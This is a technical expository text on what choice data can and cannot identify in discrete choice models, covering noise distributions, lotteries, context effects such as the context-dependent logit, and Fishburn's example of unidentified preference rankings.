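An observer who knows every pair probability exactly still learns only about D, the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. Yellott proves that two noise distributions allow the same possible pair probabilities if and only if their difference distributions match, up to a change of scale. Many noise distributions can have the same D.

The simplest example of two noise distributions that choices between pairs cannot distinguish is double-exponential noise and its mirror image. Double-exponential noise has a long tail on the high side, so an option occasionally seems far better than it is. With the flipped noise, an option occasionally seems far worse than it is. Flipping the noise reverses the sign of the difference between two noise terms, but so does swapping the terms, so D stays the same. If the commuter again has exponentiated utilities of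 6 for train, 3 for bus and 1 for bicycle, both kinds of noise give odds of two to one for train over bus and three to one for bus over bicycle. On the full menu, the original noise gives shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the flipped noise gives 63.5%, 30.6% and 6.0%.

Flipped noise arises whenever people name the worst option instead of the best, because picking the lowest u + ε is the same as picking the highest −u − ε. R. Duncan Luce, who derived the logit form from IIA in 1959, found it paradoxical that one set of noisy utilities can't satisfy IIA for both best and worst choices, except when all options are equally good. Yellott's explanation is that double-exponential noise is lopsided. Suppose our commuter's best choices follow the logit. If the commuter uses the same noisy utilities to name the worst option, they name the train 7.6% of the time, whereas a logit with the signs of the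 utilities reversed predicts 11.1%.

The main theorem is that, among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only double-exponential noise produces the logit's choice probabilities on all menus drawn from three or more options. If the menus are limited to pairs, other noise distributions also produce the logit's probabilities, including one whose formula fills at least a page. For normal noise, however, pairs are enough to identify the distribution, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent noise terms is normal, each term must be normal.

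The proof uses the Fourier transform of the noise distribution, c(t), which has an amplitude and a phase at each frequency t. The transform of D, the difference between two noise terms, is c(t)c(−t). The phases cancel in this product, so choices from pairs identify only the amplitudes. On a menu of three, the first option's noise appears in two differences, and the transform of their joint distribution is c(s)c(t)c(−s−t). In this product, only a phase proportional to frequency cancels. Such a phase corresponds to adding the same constant to every noise term, which affects no choice.

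This argument divides by c, so it works only if the transform is never zero. The normal, exponential and double-exponential distributions all meet this condition. In 1977 Yellott conjectured that the result would hold without it, but Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, found infinitely many pairs of distributions that no experiment with three options can tell apart. Their densities have rapid ripples, so nobody would propose them as a theory of choice, and experiments with large enough menus can tell them apart. These counterexamples don't affect the theorem about the logit, because the double-exponential's transform is never zero.

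Two limits matter more in practice. The theorem compares the models' predictions across all possible utilities, so a single dataset may not be enough to identify the noise distribution. For instance, three equally good options are each chosen a third of the time under any noise of this kind. The theorem also requires the noise to be independent across options. Adding the same random amount to the utility of every option on the menu leaves all choices unchanged, so choices can't identify the noise distribution once the analyst allows correlated noise.

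Yellott also derived double-exponential noise from a thought experiment. Someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from a larger menu with k identical servings of each. It seems natural that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. If every serving gets its own noise, the noise of the best coffee is the largest of k draws. For double-exponential noise, the largest of k draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by the same amount for all three drinks, so the probabilities don't change. No other distribution does this for every k. If the noise has an upper limit, the noise of the best serving of each drink approaches that limit as k grows, and the person ends up always choosing the drink with the highest utility. The argument's weak point is its assumption that identical cups get independent noise, which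 few people would accept for a real tray of coffees.

Comparing choices from pairs with choices from threes can also show that a model has the wrong mechanism. In a model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, each option has a threshold, which is lower for better options, and the chooser's level of excitement varies at random. The chooser picks at random among the options whose thresholds that level passes, and draws a new level if it passes none. For pairs, this model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as exponential noise, and it fits Dawkins's many pair comparisons about as well as the logit and Thurstone's normal model do. With three options, the threshold model implies that the worst option's share is exactly two thirds of its share against the best one alone, however good the middle option is. Under additive noise, the worst option's share must fall as the middle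 option improves. Yellott thought the threshold model's prediction was much too strong to be generally true.

### Lotteries with known probabilities

Choices between lotteries can also reveal cardinal utilities, even without noise. Suppose the never-wavering commuter can take the bus for certain or accept a ticket that gives the train with probability p and the bicycle otherwise. Under expected utility theory, people value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. If the commuter prefers the bus whenever p is below 0.61 and the ticket whenever p is above it, then the bus lies 61% of the way from the bicycle to the train on the utility scale. No set of this commuter's choices between sure things could have revealed this cardinal fact.

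Lotteries can also test the assumption about noise. For the commuter with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the logit utilities put the bus 61% of the way up the scale, while exponential noise puts it at 69%. With independent, identically distributed noise of any shape, a person chooses evenly between two options exactly when their utilities are equal, so the p at which choices split evenly doesn't depend on the shape. An observer could therefore use that p to decide between the two sets of utilities. But this works only if the commuter follows expected utility theory, and it treats attitudes to risk as strengths of preference. Someone who hates uncertainty about their journey will reject the ticket at a higher p, which will make the bus seem better than it is on an ordinary morning.

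With more than three prizes, the observer needs lotteries that vary in enough different ways. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves a sufficient condition for a logit model in which choice probabilities are proportional to exp(α × expected utility). The convention is that the worst of K prizes has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. That leaves K − 2 unknown utilities and the sensitivity α. If v lists the utilities of the prizes and π_s lists their probabilities in lottery s, then the log-odds of s against t are

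α(π_s − π_t)·v

The differences between lotteries must span all K − 1 directions in which K probabilities can vary while summing to one, which requires at least K lotteries. Menus must also link the lotteries into a single block. Choices then identify both α and every utility.

A set of lotteries can look varied and still not identify the chooser's utilities. Suppose the prizes are train, bus and bicycle, and the lotteries differ only in how much probability they move from the bus and split equally between the train and the bicycle. Every log-odds is then a multiple of α(1/2 − u_bus), so a sensitivity of 2 with u_bus = 0.25 fits exactly as well as a sensitivity of 4 with u_bus = 0.375, however many such lotteries people face. Adding one lottery that moves probability from the bicycle to the train would distinguish these two possibilities.

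Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee useful estimates. In Helzner's simulations, replacing some choices under uncertainty with choices between lotteries with known probabilities, while keeping the total number of choices the same, narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. Estimating utilities is harder still when the chooser has to judge the probabilities, because expected utility multiplies beliefs by utilities, so a change in one can nearly offset a change in the other.

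The unit problem also returns in a new form, because a scale from 0 to 1 means something different when the best and worst prizes are different. Helzner, who fitted the model to choices that two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made when sorting insurance claims and betting on urns, therefore compares values of α only within a task. For the same reason, lotteries don't show whether one person cares more than another, since giving everyone's best prize a utility of 1 is again a convention.

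### Populations of expected-utility maximizers

In *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006), the utility function varies from person to person or from one occasion to the next, with no separate noise attached to each lottery. If everyone maximizes expected utility, choices between lotteries determine the whole distribution of utility functions.

The 2026 paper *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* gives a short proof for money prizes. With four prizes, the worst at utility 0 and the best at 1, each person has two unknown utilities, u_1 and u_2. The observer fixes a lottery that gives every prize some chance and pairs it with one whose probabilities differ slightly. The share of people who keep the original lottery equals the share for whom r_1u_1 + r_2u_2 < t, where the observer sets r_1, r_2 and t by choosing the second lottery. Each menu therefore gives the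 share of people on one side of a line in the plane of u_1 and u_2. The shares for every line determine the distribution of utilities, much as a scanner reconstructs a slice of the body from X-rays taken at many angles.

This result requires choice probabilities from infinitely many menus, but a single menu of three options can test where the inconsistency comes from. The options would be two lotteries and a coin flip between them. Anyone who maximizes expected utility assigns the coin flip a value between those of the two lotteries, so nobody with a strict preference between them picks it. One of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions is that such mixtures are chosen with probability zero. In the logit model with noise on each lottery, the coin flip always has a positive probability of being chosen, and that probability is one third if all three options are equally good.

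### Why uniqueness can fail outside expected utility

Many people violate expected utility theory, and the distribution of preferences may then no longer be identified. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives an example that we can restate with prizes of £0, £50 and £100. People face two menus:

| Menu | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% £100, 50% £50 | 75% £100, 25% £0 |
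| Poor | 50% £50, 50% £0 | 25% £100, 75% £0 |

In the first population, half the people take the safer lottery from the good menu and the riskier one from the poor menu, and the other half do the reverse. In the second, half take the safer lottery from both menus and half take the riskier one from both. In both populations, choices from each menu split evenly. Lin constructs complete preferences for all four types so that the two populations have the same choice probabilities on every menu of lotteries over these prizes.

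Expected utility rules out the first population. On each menu, a person prefers the safer lottery exactly when £50 has a utility above one half, so their choice from one menu determines their choice from the other. More generally, under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions doesn't change which of the two a person prefers. An observer can therefore learn how people's choices from two menus are related by offering a single menu whose options are half-and-half mixtures of a lottery from each. An expected-utility maximizer picks the mixture of the two lotteries they would have picked separately. Without the axiom, the observer has to record which person made which choices.

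*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* shows that uniqueness holds under some departures from expected utility but not others. It holds for disappointment aversion, which adds one parameter for how people treat prizes they value more than the lottery as a whole. It fails for betweenness preferences, which require only that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. Under weighted expected utility, which multiplies each prize's probability by a weight for that prize, uniqueness holds with three prizes but fails with four or more. All these results assume that everyone prefers a lottery that shifts probability to better prizes.

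Group choices can satisfy every test of random expected utility even when nobody in the group maximizes expected utility. In another of Lin's examples, each person violates the independence axiom, but the violations are spread evenly in all directions and cancel out. The share of people who pick a given lottery from any three is the same as in a population of expected-utility maximizers with uniformly spread tastes. An observer who followed individuals from one menu to the next would see some of them violate the axiom.

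## When the rest of the menu changes an option's appeal

Every model so far gives an option the same utility, or the same distribution of utilities, whatever else is on the menu. Psychologists and marketing researchers have described many choices that seem to violate this assumption. These patterns are called context effects. A clearly inferior option can draw people towards the option that beats it (the decoy effect). A near-copy can take most of its share from the option it resembles (the similarity effect), and two extremes can make people favour the option in between (the compromise effect).

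*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Offered only Coke and 7-Up, people split evenly. When Pepsi is added, 49% choose Pepsi, 1% choose Coke and 50% choose 7-Up. The odds of choosing Coke over 7-Up fall from 1:1 to 1:50, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

### From own value to unrestricted choice

Let u(x | C) be the utility of option x on menu C, with choice probabilities proportional to exp(u(x | C)). If these utilities can differ freely from menu to menu, they can reproduce any choice probabilities. In 1985 Batsell and Polking proposed breaking such a model into simpler parts, which Seshadri and colleagues write as

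u(x | C) = v(x) + (sum of v(x | y) over each other option y) + (sum of v(x | y, z) over each other pair y, z) + …

The first term is x's own value. The second adds the effect on x of each other option separately, and the third adds whatever two options do jointly that they don't do separately. Stopping after the first term gives the logit model. The number of free parameters rises steeply with each further term:

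| Terms included | Free parameters | 4 options | 10 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own value (logit) | n − 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Own value and pairwise effects | n(n − 1) − 1 | 11 | 89 | 379 |
| All terms (unrestricted choice) | (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1 | 17 | 4,097 | 9,437,185 |

The last row equals the total number of independent log-odds across all possible menus, because a menu of m options supplies m − 1 of them. An observer can therefore identify the unrestricted model only by seeing choices from every menu, and the model predicts nothing about a menu that nobody has faced.

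With three options, the second and third rows both give five parameters, so pairwise effects can reproduce any choice probabilities. Choices therefore cannot reveal some psychological distinctions. Zhang and colleagues describe the compromise effect as a joint effect of the two extremes on the middle option, whereas Seshadri and colleagues represent it with pairwise effects. If those are the only three options, no choices could favour one description over the other.

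### The context-dependent model

Seshadri and colleagues keep the own values and the pairwise effects and drop everything else. They then fold both into a single set of numbers:

u(x | C) = sum of u_xz over every other option z on the menu

Here u_xz is the effect of z's presence on x. A separate own value would be redundant. An attractive option can lower the utility of everything around it instead of raising its own, and choices depend only on the differences. The log-odds of x against y on menu C are

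(u_xy − u_yx) + sum of (u_xz − u_yz) over every bystander z

The first bracket gives the log-odds between x and y when they are the only options. Each other option shifts these log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. IIA is the special case in which each option affects all the others equally, so every shift is zero.

The hypothetical soft drink data fit this model exactly. Pepsi's presence multiplies the odds of Coke against 7-Up by 1/50, and Sprite's presence multiplies them by 10/9. With all four drinks on offer, the odds should therefore be 1 to 45, which matches the shares of 1% for Coke and 45% for 7-Up.

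These numbers describe how the odds move, without explaining why. A population whose preferences never depend on the menu would produce the same shares. Half the people would prefer any cola to any other drink and half would prefer the reverse. Within each half, 98% would prefer Pepsi to Coke and 90% would prefer 7-Up to Sprite. When Pepsi arrives, Coke loses nearly all its buyers and 7-Up loses none, though nobody has changed their mind. (Even when the menu really does change someone's mind, it is a further question whether the change reflects a value or an error.)

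### Opposite preferences behind the same three shares

As the first section mentioned, a triple with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is compatible with any pairwise choices. Two sets of parameters illustrate this. The first set satisfies IIA, and Seshadri and colleagues give the second as an example of an extreme reversal.

| Parameter | Effect | IIA holds | Preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_ab | of b on a | 0.693 | 0.693 |
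| u_ac | of c on a | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| u_ba | of a on b | −1.386 | 2.784 |
| u_bc | of c on b | 0.693 | −3.477 |
| u_ca | of a on c | −1.386 | 2.784 |
| u_cb | of b on c | 0.693 | −3.477 |

In both columns, option a has a utility of 1.386 on the full menu, and b and c have −0.693 each, which produces the observed shares. But if c is unavailable, people with the first set of preferences choose a over b 89% of the time, and people with the second choose b over a 89% of the time. An observer who has seen choices only from the full menu can't tell whether a, the clear favourite there, would be chosen more or less often than b or c if it were paired with either one alone.

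From the first column to the second, the effect of a on b rises by 4.17 and the effect of c on b falls by the same amount, so the two changes cancel when a and c are both present. The effects on c change in the same way. The effects on a could also shift by offsetting amounts. By choosing the size of the shift separately for a, b and c, we can get any odds we like in the three pairs.

### Menus of a single size

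Observing choices from every menu of one size helps identify the utilities but is never enough to identify them fully. Let d_xz be a change in u_xz that leaves every observed choice probability unchanged. Adding the same constant to every u_xz is one such change, and it is harmless, as in the logit model. Which other changes are possible depends on the size of the menus.

If people choose only from pairs, the log-odds of choosing x over y are u_xy − u_yx. These stay the same whenever d_xy = d_yx, so we can't tell from the choices whether two options make each other more attractive or less attractive by the same amount.

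If people face only the full menu, the utility of x is the sum of all the effects on x. A change in the effects is undetectable exactly when it moves this sum by the same amount for every option. The reversal in the last table is one such change.

For a size s between 3 and n − 1, take two menus that both contain x and y and are identical except that one contains w and the other contains z. The difference between their log-odds of x against y is (u_xw − u_yw) − (u_xz − u_yz). An undetectable change must leave this difference alone, so d_xw − d_yw has to be the same for every bystander w. This means that d_xw is the sum of one number for x and another for w, say a_x + b_w. The log-odds of x against y then stay the same only if b_x − b_y = (s − 1)(a_x − a_y). So b_w equals (s − 1)a_w, apart from a constant that we can absorb into a. The undetectable changes are exactly

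d_xz = a_x + (s − 1)a_z

with one free number per option. We can check this by adding up the changes on a menu of s options. Option x receives its own number s − 1 times, once for each companion, and it receives s − 1 times each companion's number. Every option therefore gains s − 1 times the sum of a over the menu, and no choice probability changes.

| Menus observed | Undetectable changes | Dimensions, including the constant | With 4 options |
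|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | d_xz = d_zx | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 |
| The full menu | Equal sums for every option | (n − 1)² | 9 |
| All menus of one size s, from 3 to n − 1 | d_xz = a_x + (s − 1)a_z | n | 4 |

For example, suppose there are four options, people have faced all four triples, and a = (1, 0, 0, 0). Each other option's effect on option 1 then rises by 1, and option 1's effect on each of the others rises by 2. In any triple that includes option 1, option 1 gains 1 from each of its two companions, while each companion gains 2 from option 1. All three gain 2, so nothing changes. The triple without option 1 isn't affected at all. If people were originally indifferent between all four options, the change has these effects:

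| Menu | Option 1's share before | Option 1's share after |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 50% | 27% |
| {1, 2, 3} | 33% | 33% |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 25% | 48% |

Option 1 loses a direct contest but dominates the full menu, and choices from triples can't reveal this change, however many are observed. Triples can't test the model here either, because the four menus give eight log-odds and the design matrix has rank eight, so the model can fit any shares.

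On a menu of m options, the same kind of change shifts the log-odds of x against y by (m − s)(a_x − a_y), so it works like a bonus that grows or shrinks with the size of the menu. If someone's choices from every triple follow the logit model with utilities w, those choices are consistent with IIA. Setting a = w leaves them unchanged but makes the person indifferent between the two options in any pair.

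### A correction to the published proof

Seshadri and colleagues prove in an appendix that menus of a single size never identify the model. For sizes from 3 to n − 1, however, they are wrong about which change is undetectable. They state that adding a_x to every effect on x, so that d_xz = a_x, leaves the choice probabilities the same. With a = (1, 0, 0, 0), this adds 2 to option 1 in every triple that contains it and nothing to the other two options, so an even three-way split becomes a 79% share for option 1.

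The equations just before this step in the proof are correct. They require d_xy − d_yx to equal −(s − 2)(a_x − a_y), which the corrected formula satisfies and the published one doesn't. The theorem therefore still holds for the full model, but its proof has to use the corrected formula.

The mistake matters more for the low-rank model, which Seshadri and colleagues designed for data with many options. Each option has two lists of r numbers, t_x for how other options affect it and c_x for how it affects them, and u_xz is the inner product t_x · c_z. This reduces the number of parameters from about n² to 2nr. Seshadri and colleagues claim that menus of a single size can't identify this model either. For sizes from 3 to n − 1, they argue that adjusting the lists c can produce the change d_xz = a_x. But that change alters people's choices, so this argument doesn't establish the claim.

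Choices from menus of a single size can't distinguish some low-rank models. Let u_xz = −w_z in one model and u_xz = w_x/(s − 1) in another. Both need only one number per list, and both give log-odds of w_x − w_y on every menu of size s. In pairs, the first still gives w_x − w_y, but the second gives (w_x − w_y)/(s − 1). This example doesn't show whether most low-rank models have an equivalent like this. The corrected change usually breaks the low-rank structure, so assuming that structure may remove an ambiguity that the choices alone can't.

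### Why two menu sizes are enough

A change that is invisible on menus of size s shifts log-odds by (m − s)(a_x − a_y) on menus of size m. If m differs from s, this is zero only when a_x = a_y. Observing menus of a second size therefore forces all the numbers in a to be equal, which leaves only the harmless constant. This agrees with the theorem of Seshadri and colleagues that all menus of two different sizes identify the model, as long as at least one of the sizes is neither 2 nor n. (The menus of the second size need only link all the options into a single block, so a complete set is more than enough; which menus are cheapest to add is a matter of survey design.)

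The simplest case is the effect of one other option, z, on the choice between x and y. The shift u_xz − u_yz is the log-odds of x against y on {x, y, z} minus their log-odds on {x, y}, so measuring it directly requires choices from both sets. Zhang and colleagues call this shift a relative context effect and extend the definition to groups of other options. A group's relative effect is identified, even in the unrestricted model, if people have chosen from {x, y} combined with each subset of the group. The individual terms v(x | y) aren't identified without further constraints.

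The theorem excludes the combination of pairs and the full menu. With those menus, an undetectable change must be symmetric and have the same sum for every option. With three options, these conditions force all the changes to be equal, so pairs and the full menu do identify the model, but with four options they don't. In the drinks example, suppose Pepsi and Coke each raise the other's utility by 1 more than before, and 7-Up and Sprite do the same. Shares don't change in any pair, because both drinks gain equally, or on the full menu, because each drink gains 1 from its partner. But on {Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up}, only the colas gain, and 7-Up's share falls from 50% to 27%, which a researcher who had tested only the pairs and the full menu could not predict.

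### Testing for context effects

Testing for every possible violation of IIA requires a great deal of data. Seshadri and Ugander prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) that the number of choices needed for a reliable test grows at least as fast as the square root of the total size of the menus. This lower bound grows exponentially with the number of options if the test covers every possible menu, but only in proportion to the number of options if it covers just pairs. Seshadri and Ugander also review older tests, most of which compare utilities estimated with and without some of the options. In simulations, these tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even with very large samples.

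Allowing only pairwise effects makes a test of IIA more practical. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander compared how well the logit and the context-dependent model fit the same choices. With n options, the context-dependent model has n(n − 2) more parameters than the logit. That is 24 for six options, while unrestricted choice can have up to 124 more. In 1,000 simulated datasets with six options, their test rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time when it was true, as a test at the 5% level should. A test against unrestricted choice rejected it far too often unless the samples were large. However, the narrower test may miss violations that pairwise effects can't capture.

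They then applied the test to two surveys of travel around San Francisco, with 5,029 journeys to work and 3,157 shopping trips. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The context-dependent model also predicted held-out journeys better than either the logit or mixtures of several logits did.

This is good evidence that one set of logit utilities can't describe all the travellers, but much weaker evidence that the menu affected anyone's preferences. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) point out in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* that the survey's compilers inferred each menu from the traveller's circumstances. Walking was on the menu only if the journey was under four miles, and driving only if the traveller had a licence and the household had a car. Travellers with different menus therefore differed in their circumstances, and probably in their preferences too.

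Tomlinson and colleagues repeated the comparison while letting utilities depend on the travellers' recorded characteristics. The improvement in log-likelihood from adding context effects shrank, and was no longer statistically significant:

| Survey | Without travellers' characteristics | With travellers' characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 85 (p < 10⁻¹⁰) | 20 (p = 0.08) |
| Shopping | 96 (p < 10⁻¹⁰) | 29 (p = 0.36) |

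Their toy example shows how a false context effect can arise. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog over a cat three quarters of the time. Nobody's choice between a cat and a dog depends on whether fish are available. But three quarters of cat people see a menu without fish, and three quarters of dog people see one with fish. The observer therefore finds that 50% choose a dog over a cat when the menu is {cat, dog}, and 70% do when it also includes fish. If everyone faced both menus, the share would be 62.5% on each.

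Without information about the choosers, statistical analysis can't determine whether menus change an option's appeal or people with different tastes see different menus. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a population of logit choosers can produce any choice probabilities if the menus people see depend on who they are. They also derive essentially the context-dependent model without assuming any context effects, by using the menu as a stand-in for the chooser's unrecorded characteristics. In that derivation, u_xz measures how much people who are offered z tend to like x, rather than how z changes x's appeal. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, but they imply different effects of adding z to a menu, which is usually what the analyst wants to know. Assigning menus at random would separate the two interpretations.

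Whatever the cause, a fairly simple model seems to describe these data. Zhang and colleagues fitted the shopping trips with a model that allows effects of single options and joint effects of two options. Its average log loss (the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual choice) was 1.5339, compared with 1.5331 for a model that allows joint effects of any number of options.

### How a penalty chooses among equally good solutions

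When several solutions fit equally well, a penalty on large parameter values can select the smallest. The usual version, ℓ2 regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared parameters. The choice of penalty also determines what the model predicts for menus that nobody has faced.

When the data contain only choices from pairs, the smallest solution sets u_xy to half the log-odds of x against y, and u_yx to minus that amount. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that this may be the best one could hope for from such data, because it uses the cycles in people's pairwise choices to predict context effects.

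But the smallest solution also predicts context effects for people who have none. The commuter's choices, for example, satisfy IIA, with exponentiated utilities of 6 for the train, 3 for the bus and 1 for the bicycle. The smallest solution fits the three pairs perfectly, but it makes the log-odds in each pair grow by half when the third option appears. It therefore predicts shares of 70%, 25% and 5% on the full menu, when the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A penalty on departures from IIA would have selected the logit solution, which fits the pairs just as well and predicts the full menu correctly. That penalty might do worse for a different person. Pairs provide no evidence about which penalty is better, so choosing one requires an assumption about larger menus.

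Seshadri and colleagues used such a penalty on a dataset of 3,355 triplets of nature photographs. People saw each triplet and picked the photograph least like the other two. IIA fails for this task because a beach stands out when shown with two mountains but not when shown with another beach. With 120 photographs, the full model has 14,280 pairwise effects, but the triplets provide at most 6,710 independent log-odds, so at least 7,570 dimensions are undetermined. Even if people had judged all 280,840 possible triplets, 119 dimensions would remain undetermined besides the constant.

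The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, testing each candidate strength on choices not used to fit the model. On a separate 20% of the choices, the low-rank models predicted better than the logit or mixtures of logits did. The full model had a log loss of 0.843, which was worse than the low-rank models' but much better than the 1.099 from random guessing.

In a version with two numbers per list, similar photographs ended up close together, and adding a photograph made similar ones less likely to stand out. This makes sense for the task, but many other parameter values would make the same predictions for every triplet.

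### Context effects that work through features

Sometimes the menu seems to change how much people care about a feature, such as price. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people were more willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $10 item than on a $120 item. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, model such shifts with the linear context logit:

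u(x | C) = (w + Aφ_C) · φ_x

Here φ_x lists the d features of x, φ_C is the average of these features over the menu, and w contains the basic weights. The matrix A describes how the average level of each feature changes the weight on every feature. When a menu consists of expensive restaurants, for example, diners might care more about the wine and less about the speed of service. The model has d² + d parameters regardless of the number of options, and it can make predictions about new options.

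Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, treating the top-ranked one as the choice. People with oilier menus were more averse to oily sushi (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶). Each person's menu had been drawn at random, so a real context effect is a plausible explanation. In a survey about cars, people whose menus had more trucks also liked trucks more, but there the preference probably determined the menu, because the survey deliberately offered each household vehicles similar to the one it planned to buy.

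Suppose price is the only feature and every menu has an average price of £30. Choices then identify the total weight on price, w + 30A, but not w and A separately. For example, raising A by 0.01 and lowering w by 0.3 leaves the total unchanged. A second menu with a different average price would identify both, provided that prices vary within each menu.

With d features, the observer needs at least d + 1 menus whose average features are affinely independent. For two features, this means three menus whose averages don't all lie on one line. These menus are sufficient if each contains d + 1 options whose own features are affinely independent. More generally, multiplying every entry of (φ_C, 1) by every entry of φ_x − φ_C gives a list of d² + d products for each option on each menu. The model is identified if and only if these lists span all d² + d dimensions.

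Tomlinson and Benson checked this condition on 20 real datasets. All 13 social-network datasets met it, but only three of the other seven did:

| Dataset | Features | Dimensions spanned | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 6 | 42 | 42 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Shapes of electoral districts, selected features | 6 | 42 | 42 |
| Shapes of electoral districts, all features | 27 | 368 | 756 |
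| Cars, first pairwise survey | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Cars, second pairwise survey | 7 | 34 | 56 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 21 | 449 | 462 |

In the four datasets that failed, a penalty in the fitting procedure again selected one solution. The first car survey and the full set of district features both have enough menus with affinely independent averages, so checking only the necessary condition would not have revealed the problem.

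The selected district features met the exact condition even though people compared only two districts at a time. This is consistent with the result that menus of a single size never identify pairwise context effects, because the linear context logit ties the effects of different options together through their features and assumes that utility is a straight-line function of each feature on any given menu.

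That assumption matters a great deal when all the menus are pairs. Suppose price is the only feature, measured in units of £10, and its weight is −1 plus 0.1 times the average price on the menu. For any pair, this gives the same choice probabilities as a fixed utility of −p + 0.05p², with no context effect. Both models give odds of 2.3 to 1 for a £10 meal over a £20 one. If a £90 meal joins the menu, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1 under the context model and stay at 2.3 to 1 under the fixed utility. With several features, a context model with a symmetric A also gives the same choice probabilities for pairs as a fixed utility that includes squares and products of the features. An analyst who wants to allow for both curved utilities and context effects therefore needs larger menus, even if the linear model passes the rank condition.

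## Populations described by shares of rankings

As the soft drink example showed, an apparent context effect can arise in a population where the menu changes nobody's preferences. Suppose people rank the options differently. Each person's ranking is fixed and has no ties, and each person picks their highest-ranked option on the menu. The observer sees only the pooled choice probabilities and assumes nothing about how common each ranking is.

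The unknowns in this description are the shares of people who hold each ranking. It involves no utility scale and no noise, so the problems with the unit of utility and the shape of the noise disappear. It also doesn't require a list of features. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) adopts it because the features that matter are often hard to measure. For example, it isn't clear which features distinguish the television comedy Seinfeld from Friends.

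### More rankings than choice probabilities

Three options can be ranked in six ways, and choices from every menu identify the share of people who hold each ranking. Suppose the choices of a thousand commuters follow the logit shares from the first section. Commuters who rank train first, bus second and bicycle third take the bus only when there is no train. The bus's share is 75% without the train and 30% with it, so 45% of commuters hold this ranking. Similar subtractions give the other five shares, all of which are positive here.

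With four or more options, there are too few choice probabilities to identify the share of each ranking. The shares of the n! rankings of n options sum to one, so n! − 1 of them are free. All the menus together give (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1 independent choice probabilities, the same number as in the unrestricted model of context effects.

| Options | Free shares of rankings | Independent choice probabilities | Undetectable dimensions |
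|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 70 |
| 9 | 362,879 | 1,793 | 361,086 |

### Fishburn's example

In 1998, the economist Peter Fishburn gave the standard example of this ambiguity, which Caradonna and Turansick retell as a story about voters. A city is considering four policies: regional rail (a), local buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c), and bike lanes (d). A quarter of the voters rank them abcd, a quarter badc, three eighths abdc, and one eighth bacd. The voters who hold abdc are suburban commuters, and the city wants to know how many there are.

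If a share t of the population moves from abdc to abcd and an equal share moves from bacd to badc, the choice probabilities stay the same on all eleven menus. On {a, b}, rail loses a share t who held abdc and gains a share t who now hold abcd. On {c, d}, congestion pricing loses a share t who held bacd and gains a share t who now hold abcd. Every other menu includes a or b, so nobody picks c or d, and the result depends only on how people order a and b. A negative t moves people in the opposite direction. Since the only limit is that no share can fall below zero, t can take any value from −1/4 to 1/8.

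| | Original population | Fewest suburban commuters | Most suburban commuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share holding abcd | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Share holding badc | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Share holding abdc (suburban commuters) | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Share holding bacd | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Choose a from {a, b} | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Choose c from {c, d} | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Choose a from {a, b, c, d} | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
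| Choose b from {b, c, d} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suburban commuters could therefore make up between a quarter and five eighths of the voters. No voter can have any other ranking, because anyone who ranked c or d above a or b would pick it when offered that pair.

The range matters if the city plans to build both rail and bike lanes. Each beats its closest rival by five to three. In the population with the fewest suburban commuters, every voter gets their way on at least one of the two decisions. In the population with the most, five eighths of the voters get their way on both and three eighths on neither. The city can't tell these two populations apart, even with straw polls on every possible menu.

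### Swapping the lower parts of two rankings

The same thing can happen whenever two people agree on which k options are their favourites. If they keep their own orders for those k options but exchange their orders for the rest, their pooled choices stay the same. When a menu contains any of the k favourites, each person's choice depends only on their order for those favourites, which hasn't changed. When it contains none of them, each person's choice depends only on their order for the rest, so the two people trade choices.

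Caradonna and Turansick call this a Ryser swap because of a link to discrete tomography, which reconstructs patterns from totals such as row and column totals. Fishburn's voters fit into a table where the two rows represent the possible orders of a and b, and the two columns represent the possible orders of c and d. Choices identify the row and column totals but not the values in the four cells.

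A swap changes the population only if the two people order both their upper parts and their lower parts differently. Each part must contain at least two options, so the problem arises only with four or more options. With four options, there are six ways to choose the top two, and each gives one swap like Fishburn's. These six swaps are the six undetectable dimensions in the first table.

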